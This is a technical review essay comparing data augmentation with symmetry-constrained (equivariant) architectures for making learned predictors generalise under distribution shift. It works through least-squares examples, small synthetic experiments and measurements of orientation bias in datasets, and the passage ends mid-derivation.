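# Data Augmentation and Architectural Constraint as Ways to Make Learned Predictors Generalise Under Distribution Shift

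## The two approaches and how to compare them

A learned predictor is a program that is fitted to examples instead of following handwritten rules. Spam filters, image classifiers and models of molecular forces all work this way, and they tend to do best on inputs that resemble their examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train a predictor and those it receives in use.

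The people building a predictor sometimes know something about the shift ahead of time, such as that photographs will arrive tilted or that a molecule has no preferred orientation in space. They can use this knowledge in two ways. Data augmentation means training on programmatically altered copies of the data, with labels kept or changed to match. A constrained architecture can only represent functions with a chosen property, so the property holds whatever the training data contained. An unconstrained model has to learn the property from data. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) and *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) both describe an ongoing debate over which approach to use. In one well-known case, Google DeepMind chose augmentation for AlphaFold 3, its predictor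 of protein structures.

### Why low held-out error does not carry over

Suppose a car detects other vehicles with a single camera, and the manufacturer then installs the same software in a van. The van's camera sits higher, so the same traffic produces different images. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, found that detectors that work well at one camera height perform poorly at unfamiliar ones, largely because their depth estimates become inaccurate.

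The manufacturer's usual check would miss this. Developers set aside part of their data, keep it out of training and measure the error there. But this held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, so it only estimates error on that source. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the distribution in use. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

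Classical theory bounds the gap between the error on a finite sample and $\mathrm{err}_P$, but not the extra term $\Delta$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, $\Delta$ can be bounded only under stated assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) illustrate the gap in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. In every training and held-out photograph, the top-left pixel is red. One rule that fits the data is "name the animal". Another is "name the animal if the pixel is red, and give the opposite answer if it is yellow". The two rules agree on all of these photographs but disagree on every image whose top-left pixel is yellow. They acknowledge that nobody expects a real network to fail in this way. But both rules fit the data equally well, so the reason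 it doesn't must be which rules the learning algorithm favours by default. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents less contrived cases, in which training pipelines return many predictors with equally good held-out scores but very different behaviour in deployment.

Bounds on shifted error do exist where $P$ and $Q$ overlap. Aaronson and colleagues use a weight ratio $\rho$, between 0 and 1, such that any event with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use is at least $\rho$ times as probable in training. The number of examples that suffices for error $\epsilon$ then grows roughly as $1/(\epsilon\rho)$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. If something common in use never occurred in training, as with the yellow pixel, $\rho$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Other bounds include the lowest combined error that any single function available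 to the model achieves on both distributions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that one cannot in general estimate this quantity without labels from the shifted distribution, which makes these bounds less useful.

So some assumption has to come from outside the data. The mildest common one is covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Augmentation and constraint both need a more specific list of transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged or change it in a known way. If the list is wrong, the predictor learns the wrong thing under either approach.

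### Augmentation as a change of objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters $w$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ (a penalty for wrong answers) over $m$ examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(w;\, x_i, y_i).$$

Augmentation replaces the loss on each example with its average over random transformations $g$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_G$ that the developer picks:

$$L_{\mathrm{aug}}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim \mathcal{D}_G}\, \ell(w;\, g x_i, y_i).$$

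When the correct output transforms with the input, $g y_i$ replaces $y_i$. The full average is usually infeasible to compute, since there are infinitely many rotations and $k!$ orderings of $k$ objects, so training uses $n$ sampled transformations per example. Coverage is the share of possible transformations that the augmented data contains.

In the cat-and-dog example, augmentation would randomly recolour the top-left pixel red or yellow and leave the label unchanged. The perverse rule is then wrong on half the copies, so its training error distinguishes it from the good rule. If every photograph in use has a yellow top-left pixel and nothing else has changed, augmentation has raised the weight ratio from zero to one half. The basic way augmentation deals with shift is to move the training distribution until it overlaps the one in use.

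Changing the training distribution through augmentation can also add error. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) split the gap between augmented training loss and true error into three parts. The first comes from having only $m$ examples, the second from sampling only $n$ transformations, and the third from the mismatch between the augmented and original data, which more examples do not reduce. Wide-ranging transformations make the model depend less on individual training examples, but they increase this mismatch and can make labels wrong, as when a handwritten 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9.

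### Symmetry groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

Most of the theory concerns transformations that form a symmetry group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The rotations of a photograph about its centre form such a group, because two rotations in a row make a third and every rotation has a reverse. Blurring does not qualify, because it permanently destroys detail. Augmentation can still use blur, but architectures that rely on group structure cannot use it directly.

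The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces, $\{gx : g \in G\}$. For the photograph, that is the same picture at every angle. A predictor $f$ is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and every } x.$$

A classifier that answers "cat" at every angle has this property. Other outputs ought to turn with the input. If one rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same, but the force on each atom is an arrow in space and has to rotate too. A predictor of those forces should be equivariant:

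$$f(gx) = g\,f(x),$$

where the $g$ on the right acts on the output.

Averaging any function over the orbit of its input makes it invariant. For a finite group $G$ of $|G|$ transformations, the averaged function is $\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} f(gx)$. Replacing $x$ with a transformed copy, such as a rotated one, only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average doesn't change. A model that includes this average from the start of training has a constrained architecture, while test-time averaging trains an ordinary network first and then averages its outputs over several transformed copies of an input.

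### What a constraint removes

Limiting a model's expressiveness removes functions from the set it can represent. Klintebäck and colleagues study a small example in which three particles sit on a circle at angles $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$, and the task is to learn an energy that does not change when all three rotate together. The model is a weighted sum of terms $e^{i(k_1\theta_1 + k_2\theta_2 + k_3\theta_3)}$ with integer $k$'s. Rotating all the particles by $\alpha$ multiplies such a term by $e^{i\alpha(k_1+k_2+k_3)}$, so the invariant terms are those whose $k$'s sum to zero, and the constrained model keeps only these. If the absolute values of the $k$'s add up to at most 2, there are 25 terms, of which 7 are invariant. The constrained model can still represent functions of the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, but no training data can make it represent a function that varies with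 $\theta_1$ alone.

An architectural constraint limits which functions a network can represent. This is harmless if the true function is still among them, but otherwise the error cannot fall below some minimum. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that real data often obeys a symmetry only roughly, for instance because of biased measurements, and that strict enforcement can then hurt both training and accuracy. A constraint might also exclude more functions than the designer intended. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) largely resolves this concern for deep models. It shows that equivariant networks with enough depth or suitable final layers can approximate every continuous function that meets a separability condition, though shallow ones sometimes cannot.

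Constraining a network to represent fewer functions doesn't necessarily reduce its parameters or computation. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which the constrained and unconstrained networks have 1,185 parameters each. The constrained one runs its network on $n$ rotated copies of every input and averages the results, so each prediction takes about $n$ times as much computation. Some other constrained designs do use fewer parameters.

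### Origins

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a reader for handwritten postcodes that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1989. The network scans the image with small feature detectors, each of which uses the same weights at every position. In the first layer, 576 units share a single set of 26 weights. Shifting the digit therefore shifts each detector's output map without otherwise changing it, a property called translation equivariance. Later averaging layers add a degree of invariance. The network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, so weight sharing reduced the number of parameters to learn far more than the amount of computation. Le Cun and colleagues credit weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) and compare their layers to the Neocognitron, an earlier vision network by Fukushima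 and Miyake.

Data augmentation grew out of the more general question of how to give a learning algorithm information other than labelled examples. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined a hint as any set of functions known to contain the target. An invariance hint consists of pairs $(x, x')$, which need no labels, that should receive the same output, with the penalty $(f(x)-f(x'))^2$ when they do not. He accepted that building the invariance into the model gives its full benefit where feasible, and offered his method for other cases. Leen then showed that adding transformed inputs to the training data amounts to adding a penalty of much the same form. Girosi and Chan (1995), in *Prior knowledge and the creation of “virtual” examples for RBF networks*, found that for functions with radial symmetry, deriving a rotation-invariant model and adding "virtual" examples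 lead to the same formula. Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998), in *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, extended the idea to object and speech recognition, but warned that making good virtual examples for real tasks is far from trivial.

### What to measure

For most neural networks there is no such exact equivalence, so the two approaches have to be compared by measurement. The measurements that matter in every case are training effort, the model's size and the resources needed to run it, error on shifted inputs, and strength of guarantee.

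Training effort includes labelled examples and computation, and a method can reduce one without reducing the other. Adly reports that the built-in symmetry reduced the data needed but left the total computation needed to reach the target accuracy roughly the same. Augmentation usually reuses existing labels and requires more computation.

A model's size also doesn't determine how much computation it needs to run. Klintebäck and colleagues regard the parameter count as a poor guide to how well a deep network performs, and mention growing evidence that unconstrained models may be easier to train. The amount of arithmetic per prediction is often a more informative measure, and augmentation can increase that too. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Scholkopf used a support vector machine, a classifier that stores the training examples nearest its decision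 boundary. They shifted those stored examples by one pixel in four directions and retrained. Error on 10,000 handwritten digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. Training time doubled, and so did the computation per classification, because the new classifier stored about twice as many examples. Test-time averaging raises a similar difficulty, because if one model gets $n$ evaluations per input and the other gets one, the comparison mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of the extra computation.

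Measuring error on shifted inputs requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, and the result means little without the error on ordinary inputs. This error is different from inconsistency across transformed versions of the same input, which Klintebäck and colleagues measure with a symmetrisation error, the distance between a function and its orbit average. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" at every angle is wrong every time, but its symmetrisation error is zero.

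### Four strengths of guarantee

Guarantees differ in what they cover and in how anyone knows that they hold.

1. Exact by construction. The property follows from the architecture, for every input and every setting of the weights, before any training. It concerns consistency and not correctness, as the classifier with its cat shows.
2. Proved for one input. A certificate is a proof, computed for a given model and input, that the prediction cannot change within a stated range, such as a limited change to the pixels. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that this is a local guarantee. The next input needs a proof of its own.
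3. Proved with a stated probability. Some certified classifiers rest on random sampling, so their proofs carry a small, known chance of being wrong. The sample bound of Aaronson and colleagues also belongs here, although its probability refers to the luck of the training sample.
4. Only measured on tests. The predictor did well on the shifted inputs that someone tried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) recalls several early defences against deliberately misleading inputs that looked sound by this standard until stronger attacks broke them.

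Augmentation on its own normally reaches only the last of these, because it penalises inconsistency on the training examples and leaves the function free elsewhere. How much that matters depends on whether one wants accuracy or exactness. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove a sharp separation for a class of classical estimators, simpler than neural networks. Let $r$ be the dimension of the full function space and $r_{\mathrm{inv}}$ that of its invariant part. A random set of transformations $S$ matches the statistical accuracy of the whole group once

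$$|S| \gtrsim \frac{r}{r_{\mathrm{inv}}},$$

up to a constant, however large the group is. For the three particles the ratio is 25/7, or less than four. Exact invariance is another matter. When the function space is rich enough, Tahmasebi and colleagues show that no strict subset of the group can deliver it.

Low-degree polynomials are limited enough that carefully chosen rotations work better than random ones. For the 25-term model, three evenly spaced rotations of each training example are enough. They cancel every term whose $k$'s do not sum to a multiple of three, and zero is the only multiple of three that the sum can reach within the size limit. Klintebäck and colleagues prove the general result for polynomial models. With random rotations, the symmetrisation error falls only as the inverse square root of the number of rotations.

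Whether the remaining error matters depends on how the model is used. In a long simulation of moving particles, even a slight dependence on orientation generally makes angular momentum drift, and Klintebäck and colleagues expect the drift to grow exponentially except in special systems. An approximately symmetric model is usually good enough for finding the arrangement in which the same particles come to rest, because a small error in the forces changes that arrangement by a similarly small amount.

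## A toy task whose symmetry is known exactly

Least squares, which fits a weighted sum of input features by minimising squared error, is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what augmentation and constraint do. Suppose there are 400 training examples, each with 100 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1. The features come in 25 sets of four. Rotating every set by one place, so that $(a,b,c,d)$ becomes $(d,a,b,c)$, does not change the correct output, so the four true weights within each set are equal. Four such rotations return every input to its original order, so the symmetry group has four members.

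An unconstrained fit has to estimate all 100 weights. Its excess error is the expected squared error beyond the noise that no predictor could avoid. For $d$ weights and $m$ Gaussian examples this comes to $d/(m-d-1)$, by a standard formula that Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, also use:

$$\frac{100}{400-100-1} = \frac{100}{299} \approx 0.33.$$

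The constrained model has a single weight for each set, so it estimates only 25 weights. Its excess error is $25/374 \approx 0.07$, and the unconstrained fit would need about 1,600 examples to match that. The difference is far larger when data are scarce. With 110 examples, the formula gives an excess error of about 11 for the unconstrained fit and 0.30 for the constrained one.

### Why augmentation gives the same answer here

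Here augmentation trains the unconstrained model on all four rotations of each example. To see what this does, split the weights into $w = \bar w + w_\perp$, where $\bar w$ replaces each weight by the average of its set and $w_\perp$ is the remainder. The weights in $w_\perp$ sum to zero within every set. Over the four rotations, each feature meets each of the four weights in its set exactly once, so the contributions of $w_\perp$ cancel: $\sum_g w_\perp\cdot gx = 0$. When one expands the squares in the augmented loss, the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

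$$L_{\mathrm{aug}}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (y_i - \bar w\cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{4m}\sum_i\sum_g (w_\perp\cdot g x_i)^2 .$$

The first term is the loss of the constrained model. The second penalises predictions that differ between rotated copies, and it is smallest at $w_\perp = 0$. So augmentation produces exactly the constrained solution, with the same excess error of 25/374.

Training with augmentation takes about 64 times as much arithmetic as training the constrained model. It uses 1,600 rows of 100 features instead of 400 rows of 25, and most of the arithmetic in least squares grows with the number of rows times the square of the number of features.

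The equivalence also depends on using all four rotations. If the developer adds only the rotation by two places, the same argument applies to the smaller group of this rotation and the identity. The fit then has 50 free weights and an excess error of $50/349 \approx 0.14$.

So far, training and use have had the same distribution, and the symmetry has only reduced the data needed, but it matters much more under distribution shift. Suppose that only the first feature of each set is nonzero during training, and that in use every input is rotated by one place. The training data now contain no information about the other 75 weights, and the usual least-squares solution (the one with the smallest weights) sets them to zero. On held-out inputs that resemble the training data, both models have an excess error of 25/374, so a developer could not tell them apart. On rotated inputs, the constrained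 model still has that error, while the unconstrained one always predicts zero. Augmentation with all four rotations prevents this failure, because it again recovers the constrained solution.

### Averaging after training

Test-time averaging is easier to apply because it doesn't change training. People use it on image classifiers and models of the forces between atoms, among other things. In the original least-squares example, averaging the predictions over the four rotations is equivalent to replacing each fitted weight with the average of its set. The error of the unconstrained fit is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 1/299 in each, and averaging removes 75 of them, leaving an error of $25/299 \approx 0.08$. The constrained model's error is slightly lower, at 0.07, because the unconstrained fit uses some of the data to estimate differences that averaging then removes.

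Elesedy and Zaidi prove that averaging over the whole group helps any predictor $f$ under squared error, including a neural network. The improvement equals the mean squared distance between the predictor and its orbit average $\bar f$:

$$\mathrm{err}(f) - \mathrm{err}(\bar f) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(X)-\bar f(X)\bigr)^2 .$$

This cannot be negative, and it is zero only if $f$ is invariant on essentially all inputs. For the least-squares example, it equals 75/299. In practice, people average over a random sample of transformations, which only estimates $\bar f$.

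The proof assumes that the true function is exactly invariant, which rules out tasks where orientation helps to predict the label. It also assumes that inputs are equally likely in every orientation, which is easy to violate. Consider the model above that was trained only on unrotated inputs. Let $S$ be the variance of the true output, and ignore the small error from noise. Before averaging, the model's error is zero on unrotated inputs and $S$ on each of the other three rotations. Averaging spreads each learned weight over four places, so the model predicts a quarter of the right value at every orientation, with an error of $(3/4)^2 S \approx 0.56S$. The mean error over the four orientations falls from $0.75S$ to $0.56S$, as the theorem requires. But averaging would make the model much worse for someone whose inputs were mostly unrotated, and the model would still be poor if they were mostly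 rotated.

How much a symmetry helps depends on how many dimensions it removes, and the number of transformations is a poor guide to that. The group of all permutations of 100 features has $100!$ members and removes 99 of the 100 dimensions. The group that flips the sign of one feature has two members and removes one dimension.

Elesedy and Zaidi compare a fitted model with its own average, not constrained training with augmentation, although Adly cites their theorem as showing that the two differ. In least squares, full augmentation and constraint give the same weights.

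### Petals on a ring

For a neural network, one has to measure these effects. Adly's points lie on a flat ring, and each point's label depends only on its angle $\theta$. The label is 1 where $\cos(n\theta)$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, which divides the ring into $n$ "petals" with gaps between them. Rotating the ring by $1/n$ of a full turn maps petals onto petals, so the rotation group has $n$ members. Adly used group sizes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and randomly flipped 5% of the labels.

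All five families of models use the 1,185-parameter network mentioned earlier:

- The constrained model averages the network's outputs over all $n$ rotated copies.
- The unconstrained model runs the network once, on the point as it arrives.
- A version with weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, tests whether any restriction of similar strength would do.
- A wrong-group version averages over $n$ copies like the constrained model, but spaces the rotations at 0.7 times the correct angle.
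- The augmented version averages the outputs over the correct copies during training, but runs the network only once in use.

Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs, with different random starts, reached 80% accuracy. The sizes doubled from 50 to 6,400. Training and validation points come from the same ring, so the experiment measures how much data a symmetry saves and does not test a distribution shift. Adly later reran the experiment with new random starts, a faster training procedure and at most 3,200 examples. With one or two petals, all the families did equally well. The table gives the number of examples needed for the larger groups.

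| Petals | Constrained | Constrained, rerun | Unconstrained | Unconstrained, rerun | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 3,200 | never |

The augmented version never reached the target with three or more petals in the main run. In the rerun it managed three petals with 3,200 examples and failed from four petals on. This looks like a severe verdict on augmentation, but the training was unusual. Instead of averaging the losses on the rotated copies, Adly averaged the outputs first and computed one loss on the average. With squared error the difference is easy to write down:

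$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_g \bigl(f(gx)-y\bigr)^2 = \bigl(\bar f(x)-y\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_g \bigl(f(gx)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Ordinary augmentation minimises the left-hand side. Adly's version, which uses a classification loss but works the same way, minimises only the counterpart of the first term on the right. It lacks the penalty for inconsistency, which drove $w_\perp$ to zero in the least-squares example. The network's outputs on individual copies can then be badly wrong as long as their average is right, but in use the network produces only one of these outputs.

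In the rerun, Adly also tried the augmented version with test-time averaging. Its validation accuracy was identical to the constrained model's, to the last bit, at every pass through the data in all 245 pairs of runs. This was inevitable because the constrained model here is defined by averaging the outputs in both training and use, so the two were the same program.

Adly therefore limits the claim to augmentation without test-time averaging, and notes that the match would not extend to architectures that also enforce symmetry in their inner layers. Adly also never tested ordinary augmentation, which seems a more important limit. As a result, neither the failure nor the exact match reveals much about how ordinary augmentation would have done on this task.

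### The wrong group, and how much data the right one saves

Averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than imposing no constraint in every case with three or more petals. With three to eight petals, the wrong-group model needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the unconstrained model, and with 12 petals it never reached the target. According to Adly, this is because averaging over rotations that are not symmetries of the task destroys usable information.

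With four petals, the correct copies are 90° apart and the wrong ones are 63° apart. Averaging over the wrong copies shrinks the main component of the petal pattern to about 18% of its size. A network can compensate by producing a larger pattern before the averaging, which may be why this model often eventually succeeded.

Weight decay made little difference with up to 6 petals and prevented the network from reaching the target with 8 or 12. Since restricting the network with weight decay did not reproduce the constrained model's advantage, that advantage comes from having the right symmetry.

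The size of that advantage is much less certain. Adly expected the data saving to be proportional to the number of petals, and tested this by fitting a line to the log of the saving against the log of $n$. A slope of 1 means doubling the group doubles the saving, and a slope of 0 means the group's size makes no difference. The main run gave a slope of 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05. The rerun gave 0.47, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72 that also allows for variation between random starts. A smaller test with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which is too wide to be informative.

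The raw counts vary just as much. With 12 petals, the constrained model needed one sixteenth of the data in the main run and half in the rerun. The slope also depends on the target accuracy. In the rerun, it was 0.96 for a 70% target and 0.14 for 85%. Adly chose this measure of the data saving after seeing the first results, and describes the study as exploratory.

Adly's most confident claim is that the wrong group does harm, supported by an interval from 0.79 to 3.26. But that interval compares the wrong-group model with the correctly constrained one. Compared with no constraint, the wrong group's slope is −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. The counts in the table make real harm likely, but the statistics establish only that the right symmetry is better than the wrong one.

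### What augmented training guarantees for a network

In least squares, full augmentation leads to the constrained solution from any starting point. The known guarantees for neural networks are weaker. Flinth and Ohlsson (2023) show in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* that a network whose layers all start equivariant stays equivariant under augmented training.

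The proof uses the fact that rotating the input of a suitable network has the same effect as transforming its weights in a certain way and then rotating the output. The augmented loss is therefore the average of the ordinary loss over transformed copies of the weights. If the weights are already symmetric, all these copies are identical, and the parts of the gradient that would break the symmetry cancel. The remaining part is the gradient that the constrained network would follow, so the two networks train identically.

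But training almost always starts from random weights, which essentially never satisfy the symmetry, and the theorem does not imply that training moves them towards it. Even a network that starts with symmetric weights may lose the symmetry. Flinth and Ohlsson show that a solution can be stable for the constrained network but unstable for the augmented one, in which case a tiny departure from symmetry grows. They also assume infinitesimally small training steps and an average over the whole group at every step. With a few random rotations per step, the cancellation is only approximate, which can cause such a departure.

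An ensemble averages the predictions of many separately trained networks. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that full augmentation makes this average equivariant when the networks are infinitely wide, even though the individual networks are not equivariant. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends their result to networks of ordinary width, to infinite groups such as all rotations, and to training in finite steps with randomly chosen transformations.

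The argument is that nothing in training favours one orientation. Any set of initial weights is as likely as its transformed version. Training on augmented data affects both sets in the same way, so the resulting networks are transformed versions of each other, and their inconsistencies cancel when their predictions are averaged. This requires a symmetric distribution of initial weights, which ordinary Gaussian initialisation can provide, and an architecture that does not favour any orientation. An image network with lopsided filters fails the second condition for quarter turns, because turning such a filter produces one that the network cannot represent.

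The theorem applies to the exact average over all possible initialisations. Averaging ten trained networks only approximates this, and the paper leaves the size of the error to later work. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any single network is equivariant. The average is equivariant throughout training, even before the first step, so it can be equivariant and still make useless predictions.

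### From partial to full coverage

These theorems assume that augmentation draws evenly from the entire group. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) varies how much of the group the augmentation covers, in an experiment on a synthetic system. The task is to predict how the system changes in response to an action, with one version in two dimensions and another in three.

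The constrained model has about 3,500 parameters and trains on orientations within a quarter turn. The unconstrained model has about 20,000 and trains either on the same orientations or on copies that Wang rotated at random within a chosen range. Wang then divided each model's error outside the original quarter-turn range by its error inside it, so a ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate in both.

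In two dimensions, the ratio was 67 without augmentation and 119 with random rotations within the same quarter turn, so adding variety within that range did not help. Rotations covering half the circle reduced the ratio to 23, three quarters to 2.9, and the full circle to 1.06. In three dimensions, the ratio was 951 without augmentation, 38 with rotations of up to 90° (about 18% of all rotations), 2.1 with rotations of up to 135° (about half), and 1.46 with all rotations. The constrained model's ratio was 1.00 throughout, as its architecture guarantees, and Wang treats this figure more as a check on the code than as a finding.

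Even with full coverage, the augmented network was not exactly equivariant. Wang compared each model's prediction for a rotated input with its rotated prediction for the original input. For the augmented network, the two differed by up to 8% of the output's size in two dimensions and 5% in three. For the constrained model, the difference was less than one part in a million, which is rounding error.

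Larger networks and more data did not make up for missing rotations. Wang limited the training rotations to half the circle in two dimensions and to at most 90° in three, while increasing the training set sixteenfold and trying networks with up to 313 times as many parameters as the constrained one. In two dimensions, the ratio of error on uncovered orientations to error on covered ones rose from 30 to 49 between the smallest and the largest setting, because error fell faster on the covered orientations. In three dimensions, the ratio stayed between 41 and 106.

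Wang also made the unconstrained network average over a fixed set of rotations. The ratio was 466 with 4 rotations, 96 with 12, and 1.16 with 60. With 60, rotating an input still changed the answer by about 1%, and each prediction took 85 times as long. Rotating each input to a standard orientation, found from its principal axes, took much less computation and was nearly exact. This method becomes unreliable when two axes are almost equally long, because the standard orientation is then ambiguous.

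A model can have a ratio of 1 and still have a high error. On a harder three-dimensional version with 512 examples and no augmentation, the constrained model had an error of 0.43 at every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The unconstrained model did better on the orientations it had trained on, with an error of 0.22, but far worse across all rotations, with an error of 3.15. With full coverage and enough data, the augmented network outperformed the constrained model across all rotations too.

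When Wang used the models to plan a sequence of actions, the inconsistency that remained after augmentation made the results slightly worse. The unconstrained model's orientation error was 40% higher on rotated versions of a task than on the originals. Augmentation over all rotations reduced this increase to 7%, with an interval from about 1% to 12%, and the constrained model showed no increase.

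Wang's and Adly's studies are both small and exploratory. Each has a single author, uses synthetic data and small networks, and mostly relies on five random starts per setting. Wang's synthetic system also favours the constrained model, as Wang acknowledges. The system's rules are made from the same kinds of equivariant operations as the model, so the model can represent them well. Real systems may not be as easy for it to represent.

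In two of Wang's variations, the constrained model could not match the task's rules exactly. One added a force along a fixed direction, which breaks the symmetry. With 512 examples, the strongest version of this force raised the constrained model's error across all orientations from 0.44 to 0.84. The unconstrained model's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, so most of the constraint's advantage disappeared. The other variation kept the symmetry but made objects twist one another in a way that the constrained model's layers could not represent exactly. On the training orientations, the constrained model's error was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the unconstrained model. On other orientations, the unconstrained model's error was about twelve times higher, while the constrained model's stayed at 0.30.

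## Datasets in which orientation carries information

Enforcing a symmetry can cost accuracy even when it is a true symmetry of the task, unlike the wrong rotations in Adly's experiment. Suppose a predictor learns the energies of crystals from a database. Turning a crystal does not change its energy, so the correct labels are invariant. But the people who record crystals follow conventions for lining up the axes, so the database may contain each crystal in one standard pose and no other. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in the data, the crystals satisfy

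$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad\text{but not}\quad p(gx) = p(x).$$

The equation for $f$ concerns the correct answers, and the equation for $p$ concerns how often each input occurs. Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem about averaging assumes that both equations hold.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measured how unevenly several well-known datasets are distributed over orientations, and how this affects augmentation and equivariant models. Some preferred orientations carry information about the label rather than being mere conventions. Lawrence (2025), in *Distributional Symmetry-Breaking*, gives the example of the brown creeper, which walks up tree trunks, and the nuthatch, which walks down them. A photograph of a creeper still shows a creeper when turned upside down, so the labels are invariant. But the direction the bird faces is an easy clue to its species, and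 an invariant classifier cannot use it. It must use harder clues, such as feather colour.

Augmentation removes the clue by randomising orientation. An equivariant network loses it just as completely. For any loss that stays the same when the prediction and the label rotate together,

$$\ell\bigl(f(gx),\, gy\bigr) = \ell\bigl(g f(x),\, gy\bigr) = \ell\bigl(f(x),\, y\bigr).$$

Rotating every training example by a different arbitrary angle therefore does not change the loss or its gradient. Starting from the same weights, the network ends up with the same weights whether the crystals were in their standard pose or in random poses.

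### Measuring the imbalance

The test for imbalance needs no labels and no knowledge of how anyone prepared the data:

1. Set aside some of the inputs for testing, and split both the training and test inputs into two halves.
2. Rotate each input in one half at random, and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell rotated inputs from untouched ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs.

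If all orientations are equally common, a network trained to tell original inputs from randomly rotated ones has an accuracy of about 50%, because it cannot detect the rotation. If every object has an easily recognised standard pose, accuracy approaches 100%. The maximum is lower for small rotation groups. With quarter turns, for example, a random rotation leaves the input unchanged a quarter of the time, so the best possible classifier labels all the original inputs correctly but only three quarters of the randomly rotated ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

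Lawrence and colleagues found a strong imbalance in every benchmark they tested:

| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, quarter turns only | 87.5% |
| ModelNet40 | 3D models of everyday objects | 92.5% |
| QM9 | small organic molecules | 97.6% |
| QM7b | even smaller organic molecules | 89.9% |
| rMD17, aspirin | one molecule in motion | 97.9% |
| rMD17, ethanol | one molecule in motion | 79.8% |
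| OC20 | molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |
| OC20, surface removed | the same molecules alone | 96.5% |
| Crystals as text | lists of atoms, reordered instead of rotated | 95% |

Most of these orientation preferences seem to come from how people prepared the data. The usual version of ModelNet40 contains pre-aligned objects. The software that generated the QM9 molecules has options for aligning them, and the catalyst surfaces in OC20 all lie in the same plane. For rMD17, Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the starting positions of the simulations and the shapes of the molecules.

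The measure takes little compute and is fairly stable. On QM9 it stayed between 98.0% and 98.7% as the classifier grew from 27,000 to 3.2 million parameters. But a score near 50% doesn't prove that the data are balanced. One synthetic dataset consists of two interleaved spirals at different heights, so a point's height is enough to tell which spiral it belongs to. Shifting points between the two heights destroys this pattern. The classifier could detect the change only by telling the spirals apart by shape, which is hard, so its accuracy stays around 50%. A score near 100% is also ambiguous, because a few preferred orientations can produce it as easily as a single one.

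### How an invariant method can do worse

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the squared weights. An example with two features shows how an invariant version can predict less accurately than the ordinary one. Let $a$ be the strength of a crystal's electric polarisation and $b$ its upward component, scaled so that the average of $a^2$ is 1. The correct output is $a$. Turning a crystal upside down changes $b$ to $-b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged, so the labels are invariant. In the database, however, the polarisation always points straight up, so $b = a$.

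With plenty of data, ordinary ridge regression minimises

$$(1 - w_a - w_b)^2 + \lambda\,(w_a^2 + w_b^2).$$

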